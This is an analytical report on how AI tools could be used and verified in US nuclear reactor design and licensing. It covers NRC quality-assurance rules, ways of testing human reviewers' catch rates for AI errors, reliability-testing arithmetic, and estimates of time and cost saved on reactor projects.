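Applicants must also state which safety functions they assign to people, to automation and to physical features of the plant. An applicant that wanted AI agents to handle routine tasks would have to fit them into this allocation. NRC reviewers examine the allocation together with the applicant's analysis of operators' tasks, staffing and important human actions. They look more closely at designs that are novel or depend more on people. In the final tests, operators work through normal and abnormal scenarios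 while observers check their workload and performance.

Simulators can also test staffing levels. In one study, the NRC compared standard and reduced crews in five accident scenarios, in settings that represented conventional and advanced plants. But the NRC says most of its human-factors guidance still rests on operating experience and on research from fields such as aviation and defence, with only limited data from nuclear experiments. Its researchers are now studying how remote and autonomous operation would change the operator's job.

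### The federal rule on high-impact AI

NRC staff who use AI in reviews are subject to a different rule, the April 2025 memorandum on high-impact AI from the White House budget office (OMB), which applies to federal agencies but not to the companies that own reactors. It presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including safety-critical functions of infrastructure and the design of equipment whose failure would be dangerous. An AI-based finding on a reactor's emergency cooling would seem to qualify.

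Agencies must test such AI before using it and train its operators on that specific system. Someone who didn't help develop the AI must review its impact assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. Human oversight must suit the use, but the memorandum doesn't set a minimum time for a review or the share of errors a reviewer should catch. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the AI.

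An agency can't avoid these requirements just by having a person make the final decision, because AI can count as high-impact with or without human oversight. For the same software, the requirements probably apply if an NRC reviewer reads the AI's conclusion and simply agrees with it, but may not apply if the reviewer does a full analysis first.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk or seriously obstruct critical work. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them and the agency follows the requirements where practicable. This exemption could cover many of the NRC's pilots.

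### Measuring whether oversight works

The simplest way to test whether reviewers catch errors is to plant some in the material they review. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians, used this method to test a prompt meant to make people more careful. Three of the six cases included deliberately wrong advice from ChatGPT-5.1. A reactor company could do something similar with a copy of a draft chapter, as long as it kept a separate list of the planted errors and removed them all before anyone used the chapter.

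If a reviewer finds 17 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 85%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. The company would therefore need to combine results from several reviews. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because almost any reviewer would do well at finding spelling mistakes. Better choices would be a safety limit given in place of an operating range, a fact about the wrong reactor, or a missing protection system.

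Blind re-analysis can find errors that nobody thought to plant as a test. A second analyst works from the same question and source documents without seeing the AI's answer, and the two results are compared only when both are complete. *Trusting the Tool* notes that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance.

Re-analysing results repeats the work, so a company could do it only for a sample, and random samples easily miss rare errors. If 3 wrong statements remain among 1,000, a random sample of 50 has only about a 14% chance of including any of them. It makes more sense to re-analyse the results that matter most for safety, and add a smaller random sample to catch unexpected errors elsewhere.

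Override records show how often people reject or change the AI's output, and why. Suppose earlier tests suggest that 2% of a tool's statements are wrong, but a reviewer changes only 2 of 1,000. The reviewer has probably caught no more than a tenth of the errors. If the log also shows that the whole review took ten hours, or 36 seconds a statement, the reviewer was probably working too fast. A high override rate isn't necessarily good either, since people also reject correct advice. Someone has to check a sample of accepted and rejected outputs to see which decisions were right. Managers should not use the records to punish people for slowing the work, or reviewers will soon stop overriding the AI.

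Errors meant to test operators should be planted in a simulator. Some training simulators reproduce a particular plant's control room and let crews use its real procedures. An instructor could make the AI adviser recommend a wrong step during a simulated accident, then record whether the crew rejects it and how long that takes. Crews should also face the same accident with good advice and with no advice, which would show whether the adviser helps more than it harms.

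## How a regulator can verify AI-assisted work

Planted errors show how careful a company's reviewers are, but the NRC still has to decide whether to accept the work those reviewers approve. NRC staff can check the result by working out separately whether a number or a design is right. They can check the tool by establishing that the software gives good enough answers across its whole intended range. They can also check the process by auditing how the company controlled the work, including who reviewed it and which software versions the company used.

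None of these is enough in every case. One correct result is little evidence that the next one will be correct, a well-tested tool can fail outside its tested range, and a company can follow every procedure and still file a wrong number. The checks the NRC needs depend mainly on what happens to the AI's output before it affects the plant.

### When checking the result is enough

If an AI system proposes a new arrangement of fuel in a reactor core, and engineers analyse it with computer codes the NRC already accepts, the NRC doesn't need to know how the AI found it. Human designers also start from hunches, and they don't have to prove that their hunches are reliable.

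The analysis has to be independent of the AI, so the agent that proposed the core shouldn't also write the input files for checking it. The analysis has to cover every safety limit, including any that the AI wasn't given, and be finished before anyone loads the fuel.

Some results are hard to check this way. NRC staff can recalculate every accident on an AI-written list, but that won't reveal an accident missing from the list. If a surrogate model ran 100,000 cases, staff can repeat only a small share of them with the physics code. For the rest, they have to rely on the surrogate's tested error bounds, so they need assurance that the surrogate itself is reliable.

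*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint set of principles from the Canadian (CNSC), UK (ONR) and US (NRC) nuclear regulators, draws a similar distinction. It sorts AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how much the system does by itself. If a failure could be serious but people can verify the output before acting on it, as with a design tool, the regulators want a robust verification process. If people can't verify the output in time, as with an AI control algorithm, either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to contain its failures.

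The seriousness of a failure isn't always obvious. In one of the regulators' examples, an AI system recommends less maintenance on the turbine, which isn't a safety system. The turbine then trips more often, each trip can shut down the reactor, and the extra shutdowns put more demands on the safety systems.

### The 30,000-test calculation

An AI system that acts directly on a plant needs evidence about the tool itself. Suppose a controller must fail in fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which it has to act. If its true failure probability were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of passing n independent tests in a row would be 0.9999^n. Engineers who want 95% confidence need enough tests to bring that chance down to 5%:

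n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

This is the calculation behind the 59-run bound, with 0.9999 in place of 0.95. At ten minutes a test, 30,000 tests would take one simulator about seven months, or 20 simulators about ten days.

These tests allow no failures. With one failure, the engineers would need about 47,400 tests in total to support the same claim. If they corrected the fault instead, they would have a different model and would have to start again with new tests, because passing the old ones would partly show that they had fixed the cases they already knew about.

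Repeated attempts to pass a test also weaken the evidence. If a company tests 20 versions that are all slightly worse than the limit, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The NRC therefore needs to see the results for the failed versions as well as the successful one.

The tests also have to represent real demands, which is usually harder than running enough of them. Suppose 1% of real demands involve a drifting sensor, and the controller fails in half of those. If the tests leave out drifting sensors, the controller could pass all 30,000 and still fail in 1 of every 200 real demands, 50 times the limit.

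Engineers may have to repeat the tests each time they retrain a controller, which could mean 360,000 tests a year if they retrain it monthly. With ordinary software, they can often show that a change affects only one function and retest only that function. This is harder to show for a neural network, because retraining can change most of the numbers inside it at once.

The three regulators wrote in 2024 that no method existed to quantify an AI component's failure probability, and that testing alone could not give significant assurance for most AI systems. This seems too strong for a small, unchanging network with only a few inputs, because engineers may be able to describe the demands it will face in operation well enough to calculate a valid failure probability. The regulators are probably right about large models and models that keep learning.

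One suggestion is to get reliability from the surrounding system instead of the AI, for example by having simple conventional equipment limit what the AI can do. Suppose the controller and a separate limiter each fail in at most 1 in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail together in at most 1 in 10,000. Showing that both components meet the 1 in 100 limit, with 95% confidence overall, takes 368 failure-free tests of each, or 736 in total.

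The saving depends on the controller and the limiter failing independently. If a tenth of the controller's failures also disable the limiter, perhaps because both use the same sensor, both fail in about 1 in 900 demands. The NRC would then learn more by tracing which cables and sensors they share than by asking for another 1,000 tests of the AI.

### Design control under Appendix B

The federal quality assurance rules in Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50 are binding for safety-related design work, whether or not a company uses AI. They require an independent check, which can be a design review, an alternative calculation or a test. The people who do it can work for the same company as the designers.

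The rule refers to "individuals or groups", so a second AI agent presumably can't serve as the independent verifier. A company could still use one to find errors before a qualified person does the formal check.

Design changes need controls as strict as those for the original design. If an AI platform updates 40 linked analyses overnight after an engineer widens a fuel rod, someone has to verify the changes to all 40. The platform would save time on the calculations, but not necessarily on verification.

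Appendix B also requires a company to find the cause of any significant quality problem and prevent it from happening again. A company can correct the form or training that led a person to copy a number from the wrong table, but when a language model invents a number, there may be no cause that anyone can identify and remove. The company may then have to settle for a check that catches similar errors, and show that the check works.

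### Quality assurance for software

Nuclear companies usually follow NQA-1, a quality assurance standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers that the NRC endorses. For design calculations, the standard lets a company either verify a program in advance or verify its results each time. To verify a program in advance, the company has to show that the program solves its equations correctly within stated limits for each input, and that the equations suit the physical problem.

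A surrogate with five numerical inputs can fit this description, but a language model that accepts any text can't, because nobody can state the limits of its inputs in the same way. Companies will probably have to verify an agent's results each time, which takes up some of the time the agent saves. But they could verify the ordinary programs around the agent in advance, such as those that check units or reject an invalid input file.

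The NRC's guides are stricter for software inside a plant's safety systems. Under these guides, the developer should write down each requirement, trace it through the design to the code, and test it. For example, if the reactor must shut down above a certain pressure, a reviewer should be able to read the instruction that shuts it down. A neural network has no such instruction, so the developer would have to trace the requirement to training data and test results, which are weaker evidence.

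### Accepting commercial software

Most AI models come from companies without a nuclear quality assurance programme. The NRC allows a company to buy an ordinary commercial product and "dedicate" it to a safety-related use. The buyer identifies and verifies the product's critical characteristics, which are the properties it needs to perform its function. The buyer can test the product, survey the supplier's quality controls, witness the work at the supplier, or use the product's performance record. Regulatory Guide 1.231 endorses an industry method for doing this with design and analysis software.

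For a rubber seal, the critical characteristics might be its size and hardness. Critical characteristics are much harder to define for a language model, whose accuracy can change with the wording of a request. An AI company may also refuse to let a reactor developer inspect its training data, and it can update a cloud-based model without telling every customer.

A good performance record may not carry over to a new use. The three regulators give the example of an AI camera system that detects fires in an auxiliary building. If a company wanted to move it to a room with safety equipment, its record in the first building wouldn't be enough, because the lighting and other conditions could be different.

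A fixed model on the buyer's own computers is easier to dedicate than a hosted one, but it may also be a weaker model.

### Accepting an evaluation model

An evaluation model is the full set of codes, data and assumptions that a company uses to analyse an accident. In Regulatory Guide 1.203, the NRC describes a method it accepts for developing and assessing these models. The company begins by defining the accident, the results that matter and the physical processes that most affect them. It then gathers experimental data on those processes, builds the model, and compares its results with the data to find its bias and uncertainty. The comparison covers both the individual formulas and the model as a whole.

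An AI model of critical heat flux fits this method fairly well because it replaces one formula in a larger code, and reviewers can compare its predictions directly with measurements. A surrogate that replaces the whole code is harder to assess because it has no separate formulas for friction or heat transfer. It may predict the right temperature because two errors cancel, and reviewers can't inspect its internal calculations to find out.

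Scale is a further problem because most experiments use equipment much smaller than a reactor. Engineers have to show that the same physics dominates in both, which they do by comparing quantities such as the ratio of buoyancy to friction. Training a neural network only on a small test loop doesn't show this. It is safer to assess the physics code under the guide, then treat the surrogate as an approximation of that code with its own error allowance.

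### The July 2026 proposal

In July 2026 the NRC proposed many changes to its licensing rules. Two of them would shift the agency's attention from tools to processes, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

Plant owners could change some analysis methods without the NRC review now required, as long as they had adopted an acceptable programme for verification, validation and uncertainty. They might then be able to replace a slow physics code with a surrogate. This could work well if the programme required held-out tests, limits on inputs and final runs of the physics code. If it didn't, the NRC might not learn of a poor surrogate until an inspection.

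Owners could also choose a streamlined alternative to Appendix B that would match controls to the importance of the equipment and remove NRC oversight of suppliers "when appropriate". An AI company that provides a design tool is arguably a supplier. Reducing oversight of suppliers would be odd if more design work were moving to them, although AI companies have had little direct NRC oversight so far.

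### Versions, provenance and explanations

To audit AI-assisted work, the NRC needs to know which version of the AI system produced it. For a language model, the version includes the model itself, its instructions and settings, the documents it could search and the codes it could run. A change to any of these can change the answer. Even if none of them changes, the same request can produce different answers. In one case, repeated runs gave shields of 26 and 29 centimetres.

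A company can't count on rerunning the AI years later to reproduce a calculation, especially if the supplier has withdrawn the model. It is better to keep the input file, the exact version of the physics code and the results, so that engineers can rerun the calculation without the AI for as long as the reactor operates.

Provenance is the record of where each value came from and what happened to it. Suppose a company learns that one version of its AI agent sometimes reads Fahrenheit as Celsius. If provenance records show which 140 of 3,000 input files that version wrote, engineers can check those 140 instead of all of them.

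The record matters more now that the NRC's October 2026 rule lets evidence from government demonstrations support commercial applications. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) reports that the NRC still evaluates the safety of the commercial project independently. But if AI agents helped with the safety analysis of a test reactor such as Oklo's Pluto, their work could later support a commercial application, and NRC staff would need to know which parts of the analysis came from AI.

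Nobody needs to explain why an AI optimiser chose a fuel arrangement if engineers can check the arrangement fully. Explanations matter more in a control room. The three regulators note that operators can memorise the logic circuits of today's systems and readily see when one isn't working as expected. Operators can't do that with a large neural network.

A language model can write an explanation of its answer on request, but the explanation may not describe how the model produced the answer, so NRC staff shouldn't treat it as evidence. A list of conditions under which the system fails, supported by tests, would be more useful to them and to operators.

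### A safety case for an AI-optimised core

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for AI-assisted core design is a good example because this use of AI is already close to practice. Westinghouse presented a machine-learning tool for arranging fuel at an NRC symposium in March 2025, according to the agendas in NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*.

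Suppose a plant owner uses a similar tool to choose the position of each fuel assembly before a refuelling. The overall claim is that the new core will stay within every limit in the plant's approved safety analysis until the next refuelling. The case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Likely objection | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The core meets every limit | Results from accepted codes, using input files prepared without the AI | The optimiser may have exploited an error in the code | A second code with different methods agrees within the stated uncertainty |
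| The codes are accurate for this core | Measurements from earlier cores | No earlier core looked like this one | The search excluded arrangements unlike the measured ones |
| The plant will load the core that engineers analysed | A record linking the loading plan to the analysis | Someone may have changed the plan later | Staff check the serial number and position of each assembly |
| Any remaining error will show early | Power measurements during start-up | Some errors appear only as the fuel burns | Staff repeat the measurements and reduce power if they differ too much from the predictions |

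The objection to the second claim is the most serious. Suppose the hottest fuel rod in an unusual core may produce at most 1.65 times the average power, and the code predicts 1.58. With a 4% allowance for error, the result is 1.64, just within the limit. But engineers found the 4% by comparing the code with ordinary cores. If the error for this core were 6%, the result would be 1.67, above the limit.

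An optimiser makes this more likely because it uses up whatever margin it can. A human designer might have stopped at 1.50. The owner should restrict the search or add margin if it can't show that the 4% applies, even though that gives up some of the savings.

The second code isn't completely independent either, because two codes that use the same table of nuclear data will share any error in it. Start-up measurements are valuable because they don't depend on either code or on the AI, but they are made only after the owner has bought and loaded the fuel.

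### When the applicant and the regulator use the same model

The NRC's internal chatbot runs on an OpenAI model, and so did the Microsoft drafting tool that Idaho National Laboratory tested. An application and its review could therefore depend on similar models, and a weakness in one model might also appear in the other, which would be a common-cause failure in the review.

Suppose an application contains 200 safety problems, and the applicant's and the regulator's AI tools each miss 5% of them. If the misses are independent, an average of 0.5 problems will get past both tools, compared with 10 if the tools share a model and miss exactly the same problems. Real tools would probably fall somewhere in between. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so using different suppliers doesn't guarantee independent misses.

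Nuclear regulators and reactor developers already share some tools. For some advanced reactors, the NRC plans to run its own checks with the same DOE laboratory codes that developers use, including SAM and several built on MOOSE. But separate teams have usually prepared the input files, and their different choices can expose mistakes. If both teams ask the same AI agent to write the files, they lose much of that protection.

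The NRC could ask applicants which models they used and for what, then avoid using those models to check the same work. It would gain more by using a different method altogether, such as a hand calculation or a separately prepared list of accidents.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group of experts that advises the NRC's commissioners, provides a further check. In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule that focuses the committee on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" reactor technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). A familiar reactor with an AI-assisted safety analysis might not count as novel or noteworthy, although the rule also covers emerging safety issues. It would make sense for the committee to examine at least the first few such analyses,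 even for familiar reactors.

### The NRC's study of gaps in its rules

In June 2023 the NRC began a study of whether its rules could accommodate AI. The Southwest Research Institute examined the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to comply. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the institute found potential gaps in 71 of the guides.

The institute sorted the gaps into eight categories. The largest was periodic testing and monitoring, where the guides often assume that a technician does the work. Others included calculations, safety software, start-up tests and operator training. For calculations, the institute generally found too little guidance for evaluating AI techniques.

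The regulations themselves had fewer conflicts with AI. Most require an action without specifying that a person must perform it, and few prescribe a method of calculation. The exceptions are the rules on emergency core cooling and fracture toughness (a metal's resistance to cracking), which call for physics-based models with particular features. Even a very accurate surrogate trained only on data would therefore be hard to substitute for the code that calculates peak cladding temperature.

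An NRC working group then considered nine options, which Dennis (2025) lists in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*. The group preferred various kinds of guidance, from a desk guide for staff to a universal guide on AI. Its least preferred options were writing new regulations, revising existing guides one by one, relying on outside AI standards and changing nothing. Dennis also observes that without guidance, applicants and reviewers struggle to judge whether an application is complete.

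To develop that guidance, the NRC, Argonne and Sandia have been working through a practical case involving a machine-learning system that monitors equipment condition. The three presented a draft report in March 2026. On its website in November, the NRC still described its framework as "generally sufficient", with some areas where more guidance may help.

### What is binding, in the US and elsewhere

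The three regulators state that the 2024 joint principles are neither requirements nor guidance. If one regulator accepts a use of AI, the others don't have to.

In the UK, the company that runs a nuclear plant must justify its safety, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judges the argument. Under ONR's Safety Assessment Principles, which guide its inspectors, the developer of important safety software should show that it built the software well, and someone independent should analyse and test the finished product to build confidence in it. These expectations could apply to AI with little rewording, but it would be hard to decide what counts as good development for a neural network.

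The Nuclear Institute's *AI4Nuclear*, a strategy from the UK's professional body for the industry, includes plans for an assurance framework, facilities for testing AI and guidance on using generative AI to support safety cases. These proposals are not ONR policy.

The safety standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) generally bind a country only if it adopts them. The IAEA's work on AI includes a working group on AI at operating plants and technical exchanges between regulators. The NRC is writing a paper with French and German organisations on how regulators can use language software, for example to classify reports of plant events.

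| Document | Status | Relevance to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix B | Binding in the US | Covers AI-assisted design without mentioning AI |
| Regulatory Guides 1.203 and 1.231 | Guidance, so applicants may propose other methods | Cover accident models and commercial software |
| Rule on reactors authorised by other departments (October 2026) | Binding in the US | Could bring AI-assisted analyses into commercial applications |
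| Rule on the advisory committee (November 2026) | Direct final rule | Could reduce outside review of familiar designs |
| Changes to licensing and quality assurance (July 2026) | Proposal | Would let owners change more methods themselves |
| Joint principles (2024) | Not binding | Address AI directly |
| ONR's Safety Assessment Principles | Guidance for UK inspectors | Cover safety software in general |
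| IAEA safety standards | Binding where a country adopts them | Cover plant design and operation in general |

### Does nuclear AI need its own rules?

Supporters of technology-neutral rules argue that a reactor's safety doesn't depend on who did the calculations. Appendix B already requires independent verification, and applicants are responsible for every number they submit. In February 2025, an NRC data scientist said that the regulations were "fairly flexible enough to adapt to artificial intelligence", according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025).

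AI-specific rules could also go out of date quickly. A rule written in 2023 might have focused on chatbots and missed agents that run simulation codes. AI is hard to define, too. The three regulators' definition covers technologies that learn from data to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence. Read broadly, this could include fitting a curve to measurements, which engineers in the industry have done safely for decades.

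The case for AI-specific rules begins with what older rules assume without stating: that software stays the same until someone deliberately changes it, that a supplier can explain its product, and that two organisations checking the same work will think differently. AI can make all three assumptions false even when a company complies with every existing requirement. The three regulators acknowledge that existing standards "were not written with AI technologies in mind". Guidance can fill some of the gaps, but an applicant is free to propose another approach.

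For design and analysis, the argument for technology-neutral rules is stronger. Engineers can recheck the results before anyone acts on them, and the existing rules require them to. But applicants lack guidance on how much evidence is enough, such as how many held-out tests a surrogate model needs. The NRC can publish this guidance without changing a regulation.

When AI controls a plant, nobody can check each output before it takes effect. The existing rules would still apply, but they don't define what evidence is sufficient to approve a neural network that changes after testing. The NRC would need to set criteria before it could approve such networks consistently, and decide whether to allow any retraining during operation.

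Even for design work, it seems worthwhile to require companies to record the AI model, its version and what it contributed to each safety-related document. This would take little effort while the work is under way, but a company can't reliably reconstruct the record if someone discovers a fault in the model ten years later.

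## Calculating the time and cost saved on a whole project

Gordian produced a draft in one day, replacing four to six weeks of a team's work. Even if the project finished earlier by the full time saved, a ten-year reactor project would be only about 1% shorter. How much a faster task shortens a project depends on how much of the project the task takes up and what other work has to wait for it.

### The arithmetic of a ten-year project

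The stages that matter most are on the critical path, the longest chain of tasks in which each one has to wait for the one before. If AI speeds up some of these stages, and the critical path stays the same, the new duration is:

new duration = t₁/s₁ + t₂/s₂ + … + added checking and rework

Here t is the original length of a stage and s is its speed-up. A stage that AI doesn't affect has an s of 1.

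Suppose a project takes ten years, with 4.5 years of design and licensing and 5.5 years of construction and commissioning. If design and licensing go ten times faster and nothing else changes, the project takes:

4.5/10 + 5.5 = 5.95 years

That is about 1.7 times faster. To halve the total to five years, the company would also have to cut construction and commissioning by 0.95 years, or 17%. Even if design and licensing took no time, the project would last 5.5 years.

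The time saved on a whole project depends heavily on how much of it is spent on design and licensing. If these stages take three years of a 12-year project, making them ten times faster cuts the total to 9.3 years, so the whole project is only 1.3 times faster. The same tenfold gain can halve a project's length by itself only if design and licensing take up at least 56% of it.

DOE also wants manufacturing to be three times faster. Suppose 1.5 of the 5.5 years in the ten-year example are spent waiting for factory-made components. Meeting both targets would then bring the total to 0.45 + 0.5 + 4 = 4.95 years. In theory, this would halve deployment time without faster work on site, but only if the gains apply to whole stages and not just to the workflows within them.

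That seems unlikely for licensing. If the NRC's review takes 1.5 of the 4.5 years and the applicant's tools don't shorten it, the total is 3/10 + 1.5 + 5.5 = 7.3 years. Six more months of checking would make it 7.8. An AI error that stopped construction for a year would bring it to 8.8 years, a saving of little more than a year.

### A faster task or a shorter project

Stages of a reactor project can overlap. Suppose a developer orders the forging for a reactor vessel at the start, and it takes four years to arrive. Meanwhile, the developer spends three years getting a permit and another 18 months building foundations, so crews can install the vessel after 4.5 years. If AI cuts the three years to four months, the foundations are ready after 22 months, but the vessel still doesn't arrive until the end of year four. Cutting 32 months from the permit work therefore shortens the project by only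 six months.

The saving would be larger if the developer couldn't order the forging until the design was settled, because finishing the design sooner would then bring the order forward too.

Projects also wait for investment decisions. The NRC issued a construction permit in November 2026 for Long Mott, a plant with four X-energy reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reports that Dow has not yet decided to build it. Dow expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027 and could start up the plant in the early 2030s. Meanwhile, the permit lets the companies work on long-lead components and the operating licence application.

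The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned power company, got its permit for a small reactor at Clinch River in September. It had not announced a construction date and was still negotiating how to share the costs, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). An earlier permit would not necessarily have made either plant open sooner.

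TerraPower's Kemmerer 1, a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, shows that a project can run late even when its safety review is fast. When DOE chose the design for support in October 2020, it wanted the plant running within seven years. The NRC later finished its safety review nine months early, and TerraPower began non-nuclear construction in June 2024, almost two years before it got the permit. Even so, Nuclear News' *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* (2026) reported in March that TerraPower was aiming to finish in 2030, three years after DOE's target.

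In September, the lead contractor, Bechtel, left the project after failing to reach a deal with TerraPower on the next stage of the work. TerraPower said that building would continue and that the plant would still enter service in 2031, according to *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project* (Bleizeffer, 2026). *Kemmerer Plans For 1,600 Nuclear Plant Workers In Limbo* (Meadows, 2026) reports that TerraPower had not named a replacement by mid-October and that the town's plans to house the construction workers were on hold. Faster licensing software would not have helped with any of these problems.

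### How long NRC reviews take now

NRC reviews are now much shorter than the ones that gave the agency its reputation for slowness. The review of Westinghouse's AP1000 design began in March 2002 and, after later design changes, ended in December 2011. The combined licence for two AP1000s at Vogtle took 3.5 years, which partly overlapped with the design review, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance.

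The table below shows how many months recent safety reviews took. Most of the figures come from the NRC. Those for Long Mott and Clinch River are measured from the start of the formal review to the final safety evaluation.

| Project | Type of approval | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos Hermes 1 (test reactor) | Construction permit | 21 | 18 |
| Kairos Hermes 2 (test reactor) | Construction permit | 14 | 10 |
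| Abilene Christian University (research reactor) | Construction permit | 22 | 21 |
| NuScale US460 | Design approval | 24 | 22 |
| TerraPower Kemmerer 1 | Construction permit | 27 | 18 |
| X-energy and Dow, Long Mott | Construction permit | 18 | Just under 18 |
| TVA Clinch River | Construction permit | 17 | About 11 |

These review periods leave out much of the licensing work, because they begin only when the NRC accepts an application. For Long Mott, that was six weeks after the application arrived. TerraPower's chief executive, Chris Levesque, said his team had worked with NRC staff for over four years to get the permit, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant*. The 18-month review took up well under half of that time. AI drafting could shorten the preparation before an application, but the NRC's figures would not include the time saved.

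The time saved also depends on which end point is used. The NRC counts Kemmerer as nine months early because its safety review took 18 months instead of 27. Nuclear News counts to the approval of the permit in March 2026, which makes the project five months early.

A construction permit is also only the first of two steps in the usual process, and the operating licence is the second. *Clinch River construction permit recommendation follows safety evaluation* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the NRC's advisory committee left several concerns about Clinch River for the operating licence and initial start-up. One was whether the natural circulation of water through the core stays stable at low power. Such questions can reasonably wait until the design is complete, but the 11 months don't include the work of settling them.

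The recent reviews also reduce the time AI could still save. The projection that AI agents could complete a NuScale-sized review in 15 months used a 42-month baseline. The NRC reviewed NuScale's newer US460 design in 22 months, and against that baseline the saving would be about seven months instead of 27. But the US460 is a revision of a design the NRC had already reviewed, and an entirely new design might take longer.

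### How long construction takes

The seven reactors connected to the grid in 2024 took an average of 114 months (9.5 years) to build, according to *Nuclear Plants Improve Performance* in the Rosatom Newsletter, which is published by Russia's state nuclear company. The fastest, Zhangzhou 1 in China, took 61 months from first concrete to grid connection, and the slowest, Flamanville 3 in France, took 204. The three reactors connected in 2025 took between 62 and 163 months. World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026) links the shorter Chinese times to building standardised designs in series.

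Zhangzhou 1 took 53 months less to build than the 2024 average. Meeting DOE's target of a tenfold speedup would cut about 49 months from 4.5 years of design and licensing. Learning to build as fast as China would therefore save a country slightly more time.

If construction takes the average 9.5 years and design and licensing take 4.5, making design and licensing ten times faster cuts the whole project from 14 years to 9.95, or 1.4 times faster. Halving the total to 7 years would also require cutting construction time by 31%.

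The World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2025 found that every reactor under construction had been delayed in at least six of the 11 countries building them, according to pv magazine's *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025). At least 14 of the 22 to 26 late projects had reported further delays. Energy Connects' *A Global Nuclear Power Renaissance Isn’t Living Up to the Hype* blames much of the trouble in established nuclear countries on a loss of expertise and industrial capacity when new construction slowed after Chernobyl, and better design software won't replace experienced welders and site managers.

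AI could still shorten construction indirectly. Dow wants the design, equipment and materials in place before it commits most of the money, because this reduces the risk of delay in a first-of-a-kind project. If AI helped engineers finish the detailed design before work began on site, crews would have less work to redo. In the ten-year example, a company could spend a year of the time it saved in design on further checks, and would finish sooner than without them if they prevented more than a year of rework. This may be the best argument that AI could speed up whole projects, but nobody has measured the effect on a reactor.

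### What the saved time is worth

Time saved during construction is also worth more money than time saved before it. If a company borrows $10 billion at 7% interest and spends it evenly during construction, the interest comes to roughly $4 billion over 9.5 years but about $2 billion over 61 months. A company that has spent $300 million on design pays about $21 million in interest, at the same rate, for each extra year before construction starts.

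The regulator's fees are smaller still. In June 2026, the NRC cut its estimate for the Clinch River review from 25,000 staff hours to 16,500. That 8,500-hour reduction is worth $2.7 million at the NRC's full rate of $318 an hour, or about $1.3 million at the reduced rate of $148 for some advanced-reactor work. Shorter reviews help a project's finances mainly when they let construction start sooner or give investors more confidence in the date.

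### Why NRC reviews became faster

Much of the improvement in NRC reviews came before the agency launched SimplifAI, its main AI tool, in August 2025. Kairos received its two permits in December 2023 and November 2024, and the NRC had adopted Kemmerer's shorter schedule by July 2025.

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance attributes that change to Executive Order 14300, which set the 18-month deadline for new reactors and the 12-month deadline for licence renewals, and to efficient work between the NRC and the applicant. The NRC ran its management, environmental and advisory committee reviews in parallel with the final work on the safety evaluation, which cut the last phase of Kemmerer's schedule from nine months to four. In its account of the year, the NRC (2025) also partly credited simpler advisory committee and environmental reviews.

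Other projects had their own advantages. Hermes 2 closely resembled Hermes 1, so its review used 60% fewer resources. TVA already had a permit certifying that the Clinch River site was suitable, and NRC staff could draw on the Canadian regulator's analysis of the same reactor design. Power Magazine reports that for Long Mott, the NRC used a short environmental assessment instead of a full environmental impact statement and finished it in under 12 months.

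Hearings have become shorter too. Federal law requires one for each major reactor approval, even if nobody objects, and Idaho National Laboratory found that they typically delayed a licence by about six months. In 2024 the NRC moved to a mostly written format meant to take about eight weeks, though the Hermes 2 hearing took ten.

Clinch River is the most likely of these reviews to show an effect from AI. Staff finished the safety evaluation five months ahead of a schedule they had set just before SimplifAI's launch, and used about a third fewer hours than planned. But in the NRC's letter to TVA, *Clinch River Nuclear Site, Unit 1, Construction Permit Application Review Status*, Vivanco (2026) attributed the savings to streamlined processes and productive contact with the company, and did not mention AI. AI may have been part of the streamlining, but the NRC hasn't published a figure for AI's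 share of the savings.

Three further reforms came too late to explain these results. The NRC finalised Part 53 in March 2026, after all the companies in the table had applied under older rules. On October 22, eight days before staff finished the Long Mott evaluation, it finalised the rule on reusing test data from DOE and the military. The third reform, a licensing overhaul, was still a proposal in July (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

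A more flexible rule, reused test data and a familiar design could all affect later reviews, which will make AI's contribution harder to isolate. If a review in 2028 takes ten months, any of these could be the reason, as could better software.

### DOE's test reactors

The fastest recent projects avoided NRC licensing. Executive Order 14301 called for at least three test reactors to reach criticality by July 4, 2026, and DOE authorised them itself. Four met the deadline, according to NRIC. Antares and Valar Atomics reached criticality in June, Deployable Energy late on June 30, and Aalo Atomics early on July 4. Another company, Oklo, received DOE's permission to start up its Groves reactor just over ten months after breaking ground.

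These are real achievements, but at least three of the four tests were at "zero power", meaning the chain reaction sustained itself but produced almost no heat. Such a test can confirm calculations of how neutrons behave in the core, but it doesn't show that the cooling system works at full power or that the plant can run for years. Aalo tested a full-scale version of its planned 10-megawatt reactor, which has yet to produce that much power.

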